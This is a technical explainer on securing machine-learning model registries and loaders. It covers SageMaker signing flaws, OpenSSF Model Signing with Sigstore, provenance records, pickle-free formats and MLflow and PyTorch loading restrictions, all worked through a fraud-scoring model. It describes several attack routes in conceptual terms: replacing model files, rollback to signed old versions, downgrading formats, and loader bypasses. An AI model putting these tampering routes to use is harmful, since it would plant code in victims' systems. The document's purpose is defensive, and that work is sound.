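CVE-2026-83551 is the same error in pipelines. According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-83551* (1 September 2026), the library stored the HMAC key in the pipeline's definition, where anyone allowed to call DescribePipeline could read it. Anyone who could also write to the saved functions in S3 could run code in a colleague's pipeline. AWS's own manual, *Pipelines overview*, tells customers not to put sensitive information in a pipeline's parameters or environment variables, because DescribePipeline will return it.

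These flaws matter for a model registry because pipelines can register models. The example pipeline in the same manual trains a model, tests it and registers it. By default, every step runs with the pipeline's own role, so code in one step has the rights that the others need. An intruder who replaced the function in a data-cleaning step might be able to register a malicious model. Customers can give each step a separate role, so that the data-cleaning step has no right to register models.

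### The move to ECDSA and who can replace the public key

Version 3.11.0 of the library replaced the HMAC for functions with ECDSA, a type of digital signature. The private key stays on the data scientist's machine, which signs the function before uploading it. The pipeline's definition contains only the public key, which the remote machine uses to verify the function before loading it. DescribePipeline may still return the public key, but reading it no longer helps an intruder.

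AWS does not discuss who could replace the public key. Since the key is part of the pipeline's definition, anyone who can update the definition can presumably change it. This adds little risk, because a person with that right can usually add a step or change what an existing one runs without forging a signature. With the fix, an attacker therefore needs permission to edit a pipeline rather than only to read it, as most companies would expect. Companies still need to limit who can edit pipelines, particularly those that register models.

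Signatures protect only what the data scientist sends to Amazon. AWS's reference pages for *sagemaker.core.remote_function.core.serialization* describe ECDSA signatures for functions and their arguments, but only a plain SHA-256 digest for the results and error reports that come back. According to the reference page, the return path needs no key, but a digest without a key is only adequate for detecting accidental damage. The data scientist's machine rebuilds the result with cloudpickle, which can run code. The advisory for CVE-2026-1777 listed the danger that an intruder could take over the client's Python process in this way when it fetched a result.

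If the digest is stored in S3 alongside the result, someone with write access there can replace both. To sign results, the remote machine would need its own private key, and the library would need a safe way to tell the data scientist which public key belongs to that machine. A simpler precaution, which AWS suggests as a workaround for the pipeline flaw, is to give each user a separate S3 location. If the storage permissions enforce this separation, other users can't write to the location from which a data scientist fetches results.

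### Which versions are safe from the four flaws

| Flaw | What an intruder could replace | Access needed besides writing to S3 | Affected versions | Fixed versions | Further step after upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-8597 | Model files served with Triton | None | 2.199.0 to 2.257.1 and 3.0.0 to 3.7.1 | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 | Rebuild Triton models |
| CVE-2026-8596 | Model files prepared by ModelBuilder | Read access to the model's settings | 2.199.0 to 2.257.1 and 3.0.0 to 3.7.1 | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 | Rebuild models made with ModelBuilder |
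| CVE-2026-1777 | Functions and results of training jobs | DescribeTrainingJob | Before 2.256.0, and version 3 before 3.2.0 | 2.256.0 and 3.2.0 | None listed |
| CVE-2026-83551 | Functions in pipelines | DescribePipeline | Before 2.256.0, and version 3 before 3.11.0 | 2.256.0 and 3.11.0 | Update stored pipelines |

A company needs at least version 2.257.2 or 3.11.0 to have all four fixes. A team that upgraded to 3.8.0 in May because of the model flaws would still have had the pipeline flaw in September. Version 2 is in maintenance mode, according to AWS's *Version Lifecycle*, but it still receives security updates.

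For pipelines made with `@step`, the upgrade requires updating each stored definition, which replaces the old HMAC key with a public key. Functions marked with `@remote` need no extra steps, because each call creates a new job. About version 2, AWS says only that the fix removes the stored key.

### What registries record and whether loaders check it

SageMaker's library shows that a platform can have an integrity check that an intruder can get past. A company therefore needs to know what its own registry records about each version's files, and whether the normal way of loading a model checks the files against that record.

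The table covers five products. Weights & Biases is a commercial service for tracking training runs that also offers a model registry. Where an entry is "Not checked", the product may still have the feature, and its documentation may mention it.

| Product | What the record contains about the files | Does normal loading verify the files? |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Their address. Digest: not checked | No in version 2.1.1. Later versions: not checked |
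| SageMaker Model Registry | Their address, and a tag or digest for the container image. Digest of the model files: not checked | An altered file ran in Hawkins's attack. Packages made with ModelBuilder now have a digest check for `serve.pkl` only |
| Azure ML | Their address, which users cannot edit. Digest: not checked | An altered file ran in Hawkins's attack |
| Vertex AI | Not checked | Not checked |
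| Weights & Biases | Not checked | Not checked |

Hawkins's results are stronger evidence than a manual would be, but the products may have changed since his tests.

On SageMaker, a digest for the container image does not settle the matter, because an unchanged image can load a changed model.

A company can find out how its own platform behaves with a small experiment in a test account:

1. Register a harmless model and load it by name, in the same way that production does.
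2. Replace one of its files in storage with another harmless version, without touching the registry, and load the model again in a fresh process with no cached copy.
3. If the second load fails because of a check, use an account that has only storage rights to change the expected value as well, and load the model once more.

If the model loads in step 2, the platform has no effective check for that file. If it loads only in step 3, the check catches damage but not tampering by an intruder with storage access. The company should repeat the test for each file in the package and for an extra file added to it. It should also test the nightly job and a typical notebook, which may load models differently from the replicas.

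### Adding a check to fraud-score

The owners of fraud-score use MLflow, so they can't assume that `load_model` will detect a changed file. They can build a check from plain digests if they store the digests separately from the model files.

When reviewers approve version 12, the registration service computes a digest for each of its three files. It stores the digests in the replicas' deployment settings, which only the release service can change. Storing them in a tag on the registry record would be less secure, because anyone who can edit tags could change them.

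A small program in the replica's container image then downloads the package to a private folder and compares every file with the list. It stops if a file is missing, altered or not on the list. Otherwise, it calls MLflow's loader with the private folder instead of the name "fraud-score". If the program passed the name, MLflow would look up the address and download the files again, and the replica would load an unchecked copy.

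This check would stop an intruder who overwrites version 12's files, changes the address in its record, or moves the alias to another version, because in each case the files would not match the list. An intruder could still get past it by editing the deployment settings or by altering the files before the registration service computes the digests.

The drawback is that releasing a new version now requires someone to update the list of digests as well as move the alias. Restoring version 11 in an emergency means restoring its list too. The nightly job and the analysts' notebooks need the same program, or they remain unprotected. This is manageable with four replicas and one model, but a company with hundreds of models would probably prefer signatures, which OMS and the signing project Sigstore support, because its replicas could then check new versions without new settings.

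## Signing models and recording where they came from

With digital signatures, the owners of fraud-score would not have to give the replicas a new list of digests for every release. The signed list comes with the model package, and the replicas check it with a public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced an open specification for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), in June 2025.

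### How OMS signs and checks a package

When the training pipeline has finished version 12, signing takes four steps, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe:

1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model package.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
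4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the matching public key or certificate in one small file, the signature bundle, and leaves the model files unchanged.

Before a replica loads the model, a checking program does the following:

1. It verifies the signature on the manifest.
2. It computes the digest of every file in the downloaded package.
3. It compares the results with the manifest and reports a failure if anything differs.

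Verification also depends on whose signature the checking program is set to accept. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the manual for the Python library that implements OMS, explains that the user has to configure this because there is no sensible default. The bundle contains a public key, but a program that trusted whatever key it found there would accept a bundle made by an intruder.

The bundle combines three existing formats. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard way to make a claim about a file identified by its digest. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer layer adds the key or certificate. Descriptions differ on where the file list sits. In Sigstore's manual, each file is a subject of the statement, while *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by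 project contributor ralphbean, gives the statement one subject, a single digest for the whole model. The signature covers the entire statement, so the difference doesn't affect protection, but programs that read the bundle need to account for it.

A company could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that people could then mix signed files that don't belong together. An intruder could combine version 12's `model.pkl` with version 5's `requirements.txt`, which might list a package with a known flaw. Both files would have genuine signatures. With OMS, the mixture fails verification because one signature covers the whole list of files.

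Signing only a model's weights leaves its templates and metadata unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses these parts of the package, which people often change after signing the weights. According to the paper, signing and verifying the whole package would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

### Three changes to fraud-score

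The following table shows what the checking program would find after each of three changes to version 12. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

| File | Signed manifest | Changed pickle | Added file | Changed dependency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `MLmodel` | 41c0 | 41c0 | 41c0 | 41c0 |
| `model.pkl` | 9e7b | **d25f** | 9e7b | 9e7b |
| `requirements.txt` | 6a13 | 6a13 | 6a13 | **b804** |
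| `helper.py` | Not listed | Absent | **73ee** | Absent |
| Result | | Failure | Failure | Failure |

An intruder who has changed the pickle might write d25f into the manifest to fix the mismatch, but the company's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signs the new manifest with another key, the signature is valid but comes from a key the replica doesn't trust. The intruder could also delete the bundle, so the replica has to treat a missing signature as a failure.

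Some settings weaken the check for added files. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, introduced in version 1.1.0, that ignores files the manifest doesn't list. An administrator might turn it on because a cache keeps leaving temporary files in the model folder. The check would then accept both `helper.py` and an added file of custom objects in a Keras package, which MLflow's loader may unpickle. The library can also skip files the signer chose to leave out, and it ignores Git's own files by default. The fraud-score package needs no such exceptions, since it contains only files the pipeline wrote.

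The verification software can also have bugs. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report success and return a success exit code even when verification had failed. A deployment script that relied on that exit code would have loaded the poisoned model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but a company that adds signatures should still repeat the earlier test with an altered file.

### Choosing a signing key

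A company using OMS can sign models with a plain key pair, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from its own or a public certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for who owns a key). Since version 1.1.0, the library can also sign with a key held on a hardware device.

All these options require the company to protect a private key. An intruder who copies the key can sign malicious models until the company configures every replica to stop trusting that key. Storing the key in a hardware device makes it much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the signing machine may still be able to use the device to sign a file.

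Sigstore, the open-source signing project behind the library, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the training pipeline for a model like fraud-score would use it:

1. The pipeline obtains a token that proves its identity from the service it runs on, such as GitHub or Google Cloud.
2. It presents the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate for that identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
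3. The pipeline signs the model.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

A replica can verify the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the bundle includes proof that the log contains the entry. For a pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, the identity in the certificate includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch, so the fraud-score replicas could accept signatures from the production training workflow and reject those from an experimental branch.

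The log also helps the company notice misuse. If an intruder uses the pipeline's identity to sign a malicious model, the log will contain an entry that matches no training run. Someone at the company has to check for such entries, and a replica may already have loaded the model by the time they find one.

A company that doesn't want its signing activity in a public log can run a private Sigstore system or use ordinary keys. Sources differ on whether replicas without internet access can check Sigstore signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that checking a signature requires access to Sigstore's public services, so clusters without internet access should use keys or certificates. However, Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification as a feature. Whether it works may depend on the software version and on whether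 the replica already has the public keys it needs, so a company should test this before blocking outbound traffic.

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore as the default because signers don't have to guard or replace keys. The project still supports traditional keys for companies that haven't adopted Sigstore or already have a signing system.

### How long checking takes

To check a signature, a replica has to read and hash every file, which could delay the start of a very large model. Kliukovkin measured this delay with test files the size of common language models, using the hash function SHA-256.

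| Package size | Download only | Hashing during the download | Hashing after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes to the largest download, because the machine had to read all 140 GB from disk again. The test machine had a fairly slow disk, so the delay would probably be shorter on faster storage. These figures exclude the time to verify the signature, which doesn't grow with model size.

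The published OMS tool checks a folder that is already on disk, so it works like the slower method. A company with very large models may want to build hashing into its download program.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system hashes models on a graphics processor (GPU) and was up to 269 times as fast as the processor-based method they compared it with. Fraud-score is a small scikit-learn model, so its owners would hardly notice the delay with any of these methods.

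### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid OMS signature proves that the holder of a certain key or identity signed exactly these files. Four things can still be wrong.

| Remaining problem | Remedy | What OMS contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The files were malicious before signing | A protected training system and provenance records | The identity of the signer |
| The signer had no authority over this model | An identity policy for each model | A check of the signer's key or identity |
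| The package is an old version | A signed link between name and version, compared with the approved release | A signature on any file that contains the name and version |
| The files changed after the check | Verification in the process that loads the model | A library that the loading program can call |

If an intruder adds a command to `model.pkl` before the pipeline signs it, the malicious file will pass signature verification. Google, which helped develop the library, says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

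Signing a model early leaves less time for someone to change its files unnoticed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as close as possible to the model's creation and describes a second signature at publication as worthwhile. If the registration service signs version 12 an hour after training ends, anyone who can write to the training bucket has that hour to replace the pickle. If the training pipeline signs first and the registration service verifies that signature before adding its own, a replaced pickle fails verification.

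The same applies to files that a training job reads. In a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's machine learning group, describes how interns sabotaged a colleague's training job by altering a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model. The job then restarted from the altered file. A signature check before the restart could have revealed the change.

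Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the company trusts the signer. The company needs an identity policy, a rule about whose signatures the replicas accept. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against this policy before checking the files.

A rule that accepts any employee's email address would be too broad, because an intruder using the phished data scientist's account in Hawkins's Azure ML scenario could sign a malicious model. A better rule accepts only signatures from the registration service. But if that service also signs the credit team's models, an intruder could put a signed credit model at fraud-score's address and it would pass the signature check. The company could prevent this by using a different signing identity for each model, or by having the replicas check the model's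 name as well.

The signature on the faulty version 7 stays valid after the company replaces that version, so the replicas will still accept its files. An intruder can move the "production" alias back to version 7, or copy version 7's files and signature bundle to version 12's address. Security engineers call this a rollback attack.

A rollback runs the intruder's code only if the old version already contained it, as when the company signed a malicious model by mistake and later withdrew it. A rollback can also restore a dependency with a known flaw or a model that misses a common type of fraud.

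Kliukovkin proposes tying each signature to the model's name and, where possible, its version. OMS can support this but doesn't do it automatically. OpenSSF's example verification commands take a model folder, a signature file and an expected signer, but no expected version. Sigstore's release notes mention a model name, but the tool apparently takes it from the folder name.

The fraud-score company could add a small file containing "fraud-score, version 12" to the package. Because OMS signs every file, nobody could change the version number without invalidating the signature. MLflow assigns version numbers at registration, so the registration service would have to verify the pipeline's signature, add this file, and then sign the package again.

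The replicas also need to check the model's version, and the number they check it against can't come from the registry. If it came from the "production" alias, an intruder who moved the alias to version 7 would change that number too. The company could keep the exact version number in the deployment settings, but someone would have to update it at each release. A minimum version is more convenient. With a minimum of 11, the replicas would accept version 12 and its tested predecessor but reject version 7.

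Another option is a signed release statement with an expiry date, such as "production is version 12 until Friday". Replicas would refuse an expired statement, so an intruder could not reuse an old one for long. However, fraud-score would stop loading if the company forgot to renew the statement. Kliukovkin's proposal leaves open how to detect outdated signatures.

The signature check covers the files as they were when the checking program read them. If an intruder swaps a file in the replica's temporary folder after that, the loader opens an unverified file.

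This gap can also appear in normal operation. KServe's helper container passes the downloaded model to the model server through a shared folder. Kliukovkin's proposal would have the helper verify the signature, but another container in the same pod might be able to change the files afterwards. The helper also doesn't run again if only the model server restarts, so the server would reload files that the helper might have checked days earlier. Giving the server read-only access reduces the risk, but other containers may still have write access.

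CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk into memory. The safest method for a small model is to read each file into memory once, check that copy, and pass the same copy to the loader. MLflow's loader expects a folder, so the fraud-score replicas would again need a private folder, and the model would have to be verified each time the serving process starts.

Sentry checks even later, once the weights are in GPU memory. This helps against altered weights, but probably not against a malicious pickle, whose code would already have run.

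Converting a model creates files that the original signature doesn't cover. Companies often convert models to save memory, for example through quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. CoSAI recommends signing every converted copy. Otherwise, a company may verify the original and then load an unsigned copy.

### What provenance records add

A signature on version 12 of a model identifies who approved the files. A provenance record links the files' digest to the pipeline, code revision and dataset that produced them.

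The usual format for recording where a model came from is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which builds on in-toto. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record contains the identity of the system that built the software, its instructions and parameters, its environment variables and the digests of its dependencies. Companies should keep secrets out of the environment variables, since the record could expose those secrets much as SageMaker's settings exposed HMAC keys. Sigstore's model-signing project includes a separate tool that generates SLSA records for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

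The record is useful only if something compares it with the company's rules. The owners of fraud-score might accept a version only if the production pipeline trained it, from reviewed code and an approved dataset. Three attacks show what this rule would catch:

- An intruder builds a malicious model on a laptop and uses stolen credentials to register it as version 13. The model has no record from the production pipeline, so the rule rejects it.
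- An intruder changes the training code with a stolen token, as in one of Hawkins's scenarios. The pipeline runs the new code and accurately records its revision. The rule rejects the model because nobody has reviewed that revision.
- An intruder takes over the training machine and alters an installed library so that it adds a command to `model.pkl` as the job saves it. The pipeline, code revision and dataset are all the expected ones, so the rule accepts the model.

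In the third attack, the record can be true in every detail. The approved pipeline ran the approved code on the approved data, and the digest matches the malicious file, but the record has no entry for the altered library. Listing the digest of every installed library would help only if the program that computes the digests runs outside the intruder's control.

CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several systems, such as the one that produces the model and the one that signs the claims about it. This depends on the company keeping training and signing separate. If the training job can request its own signing certificate from Sigstore, an intruder who controls the job can request one too, so compromising one machine is enough.

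The company can make this attack harder by having a separate service write and sign the record, and by starting each training run on a clean machine. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes SLSA's original levels, which ranged from a basic record of the build to an isolated build with review by two people. Kliukovkin also cites Atlas, a research system that uses special hardware to attest to the steps in a model's lifecycle. These measures protect the process that creates the record, but reviewers can still approve malicious code or data by mistake.

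*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* also notes that SLSA doesn't cover the route from the build system to the user. An intruder could therefore leave version 12's genuine record in place and replace the files. Each replica still has to compare the files it downloaded with the digest in the record, or check their OMS signature.

An intruder might also remove a record that would reveal a problem. ralphbean argues in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that the OMS signature shouldn't cover other signed statements about the model, because people need to add statements later, such as the results of a security scan. The replicas' policy should instead refuse any model that lacks an important statement. OpenSSF plans to combine these statements in a single file for version 2 of OMS, since a model converted many times could otherwise collect dozens of files.

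Provenance records are also useful after an attack. If a company discovers that an attacker controlled a training machine throughout March, it can use the records to find the models that machine produced, as long as the records identify individual machines. Maruseac describes a similar use of GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that collects such records. A company could mark a dataset as unsuitable and get a list of all the models trained on it.

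### Who signs models, and who checks

Publishers of public models have started to sign them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a public model registry, since March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS library on 4 April, after NVIDIA had started signing. OpenSSF says that some early adopters used a test format that version 1.0 didn't support. Version 1.0.1 restored support for signatures in that format. By July 2026, Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, was also using the library to sign models during upload and verify them on its own servers.

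NVIDIA's packaged model servers, called NIM, automatically compare the checksums of the files they download. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate procedure. The customer has to find the right model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification tool.

This procedure checks a copy of the model that the customer has downloaded separately. Unless the customer then serves that copy, the NIM server may load another one, protected only by the checksums. The instructions also have the customer download the certificate from NVIDIA's NGC service. A customer who does this each time relies on that service to supply the right certificate, so keeping a trusted copy is safer.

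Some deployment tools can block unsigned models. Kliukovkin describes Sigstore's model validation operator, which Red Hat donated and ships in one of its products. When someone starts a Kubernetes pod with a certain label, the operator adds a container that first verifies the model's OMS signature. If a team forgets the label, the operator doesn't check the model. The operator also needs the model to be on disk already, whereas KServe downloads it when the pod starts.

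Companies can also package a model as a container image. Tools such as Kyverno can then check the image's signature before Kubernetes starts the pod, although they may need extra configuration for models. These tools cannot check a model that KServe downloads from S3, because the download happens after they have approved the pod.

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe itself verify OMS signatures on such downloads. The proposal was under review when he published it in July 2026. In strict mode, the model server would not start if the signature was missing, the files didn't match it or the checking program crashed. A second mode, meant to help companies that still have unsigned models, would only issue a warning. Kliukovkin stresses that this mode offers no protection.

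With strict checking, an intruder who can write to storage but can't forge a signature can still damage a file, and any fraud-score replica that restarts would then fail. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, which seems reasonable for a system that handles payments. The company can prepare for it by keeping a clean copy of the package where the intruder can't write.

Neither OpenSSF nor Kliukovkin says how many organisations verify the models in their own registries. The number of signed models in a public catalogue is a poor substitute for that figure, because publishers can sign models that nobody checks. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual task. In the same month, Maruseac described automatic checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility. A company that signs its models today therefore can't assume that its loaders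 check the signatures.

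## Restricting formats and loaders, and scanning model files

A poisoned version of fraud-score reaches the loader if its signature is valid or if the replicas never check signatures. The company can still keep the intruder's code from running by using a file format that can't carry code, restricting what the loader may do, or scanning the file before loading it.

### What safetensors and skops files can contain

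Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights, as named arrays of numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Independent auditors have examined it, and Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure.

The loading program also needs code that defines the model's structure. An installed library supplies it for common types of neural network, but the code for an unusual design often comes in the model package and needs its own protection.

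Safetensors suits neural networks, but fraud-score is a scikit-learn model. Suppose it scales the payment amounts and passes them to a set of decision trees. The loader has to rebuild these parts as Python objects, and skops can store them without pickle. According to skops's documentation, loading works as follows:

1. The loader reads through the file and collects the type of every object in it.
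2. It compares these types with a list of trusted ones, which covers most of scikit-learn by default and any types the user has added.
3. It builds the objects only if it finds every type on the list. Otherwise, it stops with an error.

Unlike pickle, which builds objects as it reads, skops first checks their types against a trusted list, so its protection depends on that list. In 2024, HiddenLayer showed that a skops file could run code if the user told the loader to trust everything in it, and that both examples in a scikit-learn tutorial would have allowed this. Version 0.10 of skops removed the option to trust everything. A user can still copy all the unknown types from a file into the trusted list, which has the same effect if nobody reviews them.

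### What conversion costs, and which models can't be converted

For a scikit-learn model, the main alternatives to pickle are skops and ONNX. According to scikit-learn's *Model persistence*, skops is slower than pickle, supports fewer types and needs the same software environment as the training job. ONNX runs without Python and is the most secure option the page lists, but it doesn't support every scikit-learn model. It also discards the original Python object, so an analyst examining fraud-score's trees in Python would need a separate copy of that object.

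Skops can't store custom Python functions. If the fraud team had written a function that converts currencies before scoring, they could not save the model with that function inside. The team could move the conversion into the serving program, or rewrite it as a class, install that class on every replica and add it to the trusted list.

MLflow can save PyTorch models in a format called pt2, which records the model's calculations as a graph. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* explains that the developer has to supply an example input, that the inputs must be tensors (arrays of numbers), and that the format doesn't support TorchScript models. A model saved on one graphics processor must also be loaded on that same device, which is inconvenient for a company that trains on graphics processors and serves on ordinary processors.

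Some files are pickles whatever format the company prefers. For example, MLflow stores SHAP explainers, which show how much each input contributed to a prediction, only as pickles. A bank that has to explain why it blocked a payment may well store one with its fraud model.

Converting an old model can trigger an attack, because the `skops convert` command loads the pickle to save it again, which runs any malicious code in the file. The owners of fraud-score could avoid this by having the training pipeline save the next version with skops. If they need to convert version 12, they should first check `model.pkl` against a digest stored in a protected place, then convert it on an isolated machine without credentials. Either way, they should score the same payments with the old and new files and compare the scores before release.

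### Flaws in the skops loader

A format that can't name arbitrary functions still needs a loader without serious bugs. The changelog of skops lists several security fixes:

- Version 0.12 tightened the checks on two kinds of entry that refer to methods and operators.
- Before version 0.15, a file containing a NumPy random number generator could make the loader call a function from NumPy's random module, even though the check reported nothing untrusted.
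- Also before version 0.15, the command for updating old skops files trusted every type in them, so a malicious file could run code.
- Version 0.17 rejects files in which an entry holds the wrong kind of content, before it builds any objects.

Version 0.15 also stopped trusting two scikit-learn tree types by default. Skops checks an object's type but not all the numbers inside it, so a manipulated tree could point to a nonexistent node and crash the process during prediction. The owners of fraud-score would have to trust the tree type explicitly and accept that risk, which is much smaller than the risk of code execution. MLflow's guide shows a decision tree saved without a trusted list, so the company should test that approach with a current version of skops before relying on it.

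Updates fix these flaws but cannot make a malicious pickle safe. Still, the claim in MLflow's reference manual that skops "guarantees safe deserialization" is too strong. The skops developers advise people to load files only from sources they trust, and the changelog supports their caution.

### An intruder can change the format back

A safe format protects a registry only if the loader rejects all other formats. Suppose version 13 of fraud-score is a skops file. An intruder who can write to its folder can replace it with a pickle and edit `MLmodel` to match. If the replicas still accept pickles because older models need them, they will load the intruder's file despite the move to skops.

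Checking file names isn't enough, because the loader may use the package's metadata to decide how to read a file. The rule for which formats and loaders are allowed has to be set somewhere the intruder can't write to, such as the container image or the deployment settings.

Extra files can also reintroduce pickle. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of well-known language models that included a pickle file containing the training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

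MLflow may have a similar gap in how it handles trusted types. Developers supply a list of these types when they save a model, and MLflow's function for loading scikit-learn models has no parameter for one. The function therefore presumably reads the list from the model package, where an intruder could add to it.

The owners of fraud-score could avoid both problems with a small loading program in the container image. It would open one named file with skops, use a trusted list from the image and ignore `MLmodel`. But the company would have to change the program whenever a new version needed another type or library.

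### MLflow's two loader settings

A company can also restrict MLflow's own loader. The first step is to stop saving new models as pickles. According to MLflow's reference manual, the two functions that save a scikit-learn model, `log_model` and `save_model`, now use skops by default. Automatic logging, which saves models as a script trains them, still uses cloudpickle by default.

MLflow's guide, however, still lists the wider change to pickle-free defaults as upcoming. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements, also includes a change in version 3.17.0 that keeps older defaults for Databricks. A training script should therefore specify the skops format instead of relying on the default.

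The format a model is saved in does not limit what a replica will load. MLflow has two environment variables that restrict loading. `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION` covers only pickles. `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`, introduced in version 3.18.0, covers other ways for a package to run code and replaces the older variable. MLflow recommends leaving the newer variable at "true" only for models from trusted sources. However, "true" is the default, to keep existing models working, so an administrator has to change it to get any protection.

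| What the program loads | Pickle setting "false" | Code execution setting "false" |
|---|---|---|
| A pickle or cloudpickle model | Refused | Refused |
| A package with its own source code folder | Loads | Refused |
| A model stored as a Python script | Loads | Refused |
| A Transformers model with custom code | Loads | Refused |
| A skops model, through MLflow's general loader | Loads | Refused |
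| A skops model, through the scikit-learn loader | Loads if its types are trusted | Loads if its types are trusted |

The general loader, `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model`, imports whatever module is named in `MLmodel`. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) reports this as CVE-2026-79721, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and lists no fixed version. The newer setting prevents this by blocking the general loader entirely.

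That would break fraud-score's replicas if they used the general loader. The company would have to change them to call `mlflow.sklearn.load_model` instead. It also could not use MLflow's ready-made serving command, which depends on the general loader. A company with models from ten libraries would need a separate loading call for each library.

The newer setting also rejects a model stored in a folder where Python looks for modules, such as the program's current directory. If the replicas download fraud-score to a private folder and check its digests there, that folder must not be one that Python searches for modules.

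Setting the variable on the training machine can also affect which packages MLflow records for a model. MLflow normally loads a model while saving it, to work out which packages it needs. If the setting blocks that load, MLflow issues a warning and records only a default list. The training pipeline should therefore list fraud-score's dependencies explicitly.

The company also has to set the variable for the nightly job and the analysts' notebooks, and an intruder who can edit the deployment settings can change it back.

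The settings also don't control what deployment tools install. MLflow can now record a digest for every package in a model's dependency list if the project uses uv, a Python package manager. Installation then fails if someone has republished a package with different contents under the same version number. This doesn't help if the intruder can edit the list and its digests.

### Models that ignored the pickle setting

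The older variable works only if the code for each model type checks it, and some of that code did not. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* describes how MLflow's code for statsmodels, a library for statistical models, skipped the check and loaded models as pickles even when an administrator had set the variable to "false". The advisory lists versions from 2.1.0 up to but not including 3.15.0 as affected.

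This mattered even to companies that had never used statsmodels, because the general loader gets the model type from the model package's metadata. SecureLayer7 recommends upgrading and limiting who can write to the artifact store.

Version 3.17.0, released on 7 October 2026, added the same missing check for models from PaddlePaddle, a deep learning framework. A company that relies on the older variable needs that version or later. Because the same kind of omission has occurred twice, the company should probably also test the setting with a harmless pickle for every model type its loader accepts.

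MLflow skips most of these restrictions in Databricks Runtime and Databricks Model Serving, so pickles and packages with their own code load however the variables are set. According to MLflow, Databricks' managed storage already protects model files from unauthorised changes. That is a reasonable defence against an intruder who overwrites files directly, but it is less convincing against one who uses a data scientist's stolen account to register a malicious version, because the storage system would treat that change as authorised.

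### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch normally saves models as pickles. Its weights-only mode still reads the pickle's instructions but permits only a short list of functions, mostly those needed to rebuild arrays of weights. If a file names any other function, loading stops before the function runs. PyTorch introduced the mode in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model this mode would reject under its default allowlist. The rejected models used 36 functions not on the list, many from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

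Users can add functions to the list, but they must judge for themselves whether each one is safe. They can also turn the mode off, as Flair's developers did in their library. A company should therefore check whether any of the libraries it uses turn the mode off.

Weights-only loading, the default mode, has had flaws too. MLflow requires PyTorch 2.10 or later for one of its safety checks because older versions have known vulnerabilities in this mode. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report an attack that bypasses it, which they believe is the first to do so. Weights-only loading is still much safer than unrestricted pickle, but a company shouldn't use it as a reason to give the serving container more access.

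The pt2 format relies on pickle more than its description suggests, because PyTorch loads some parts of a pt2 file with weights-only mode turned off. If an administrator has set the code execution variable to "false", MLflow therefore first checks that weights-only mode would accept every part, and refuses the file otherwise. MLflow added a check of pt2 files for the older variable in version 3.17.0. MLflow's guide doesn't indicate that this check takes place with the default settings.

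None of this helps fraud-score directly, because PyTorch's list is designed for PyTorch models. A scikit-learn pickle needs a different list.

### How PickleBall builds a list for each library

PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, automatically creates lists of the functions that a model file may call when it is loaded. It derives each list from the source code of the library that defines the model, on the assumption that a benign file needs only the functions required to rebuild that type of model.

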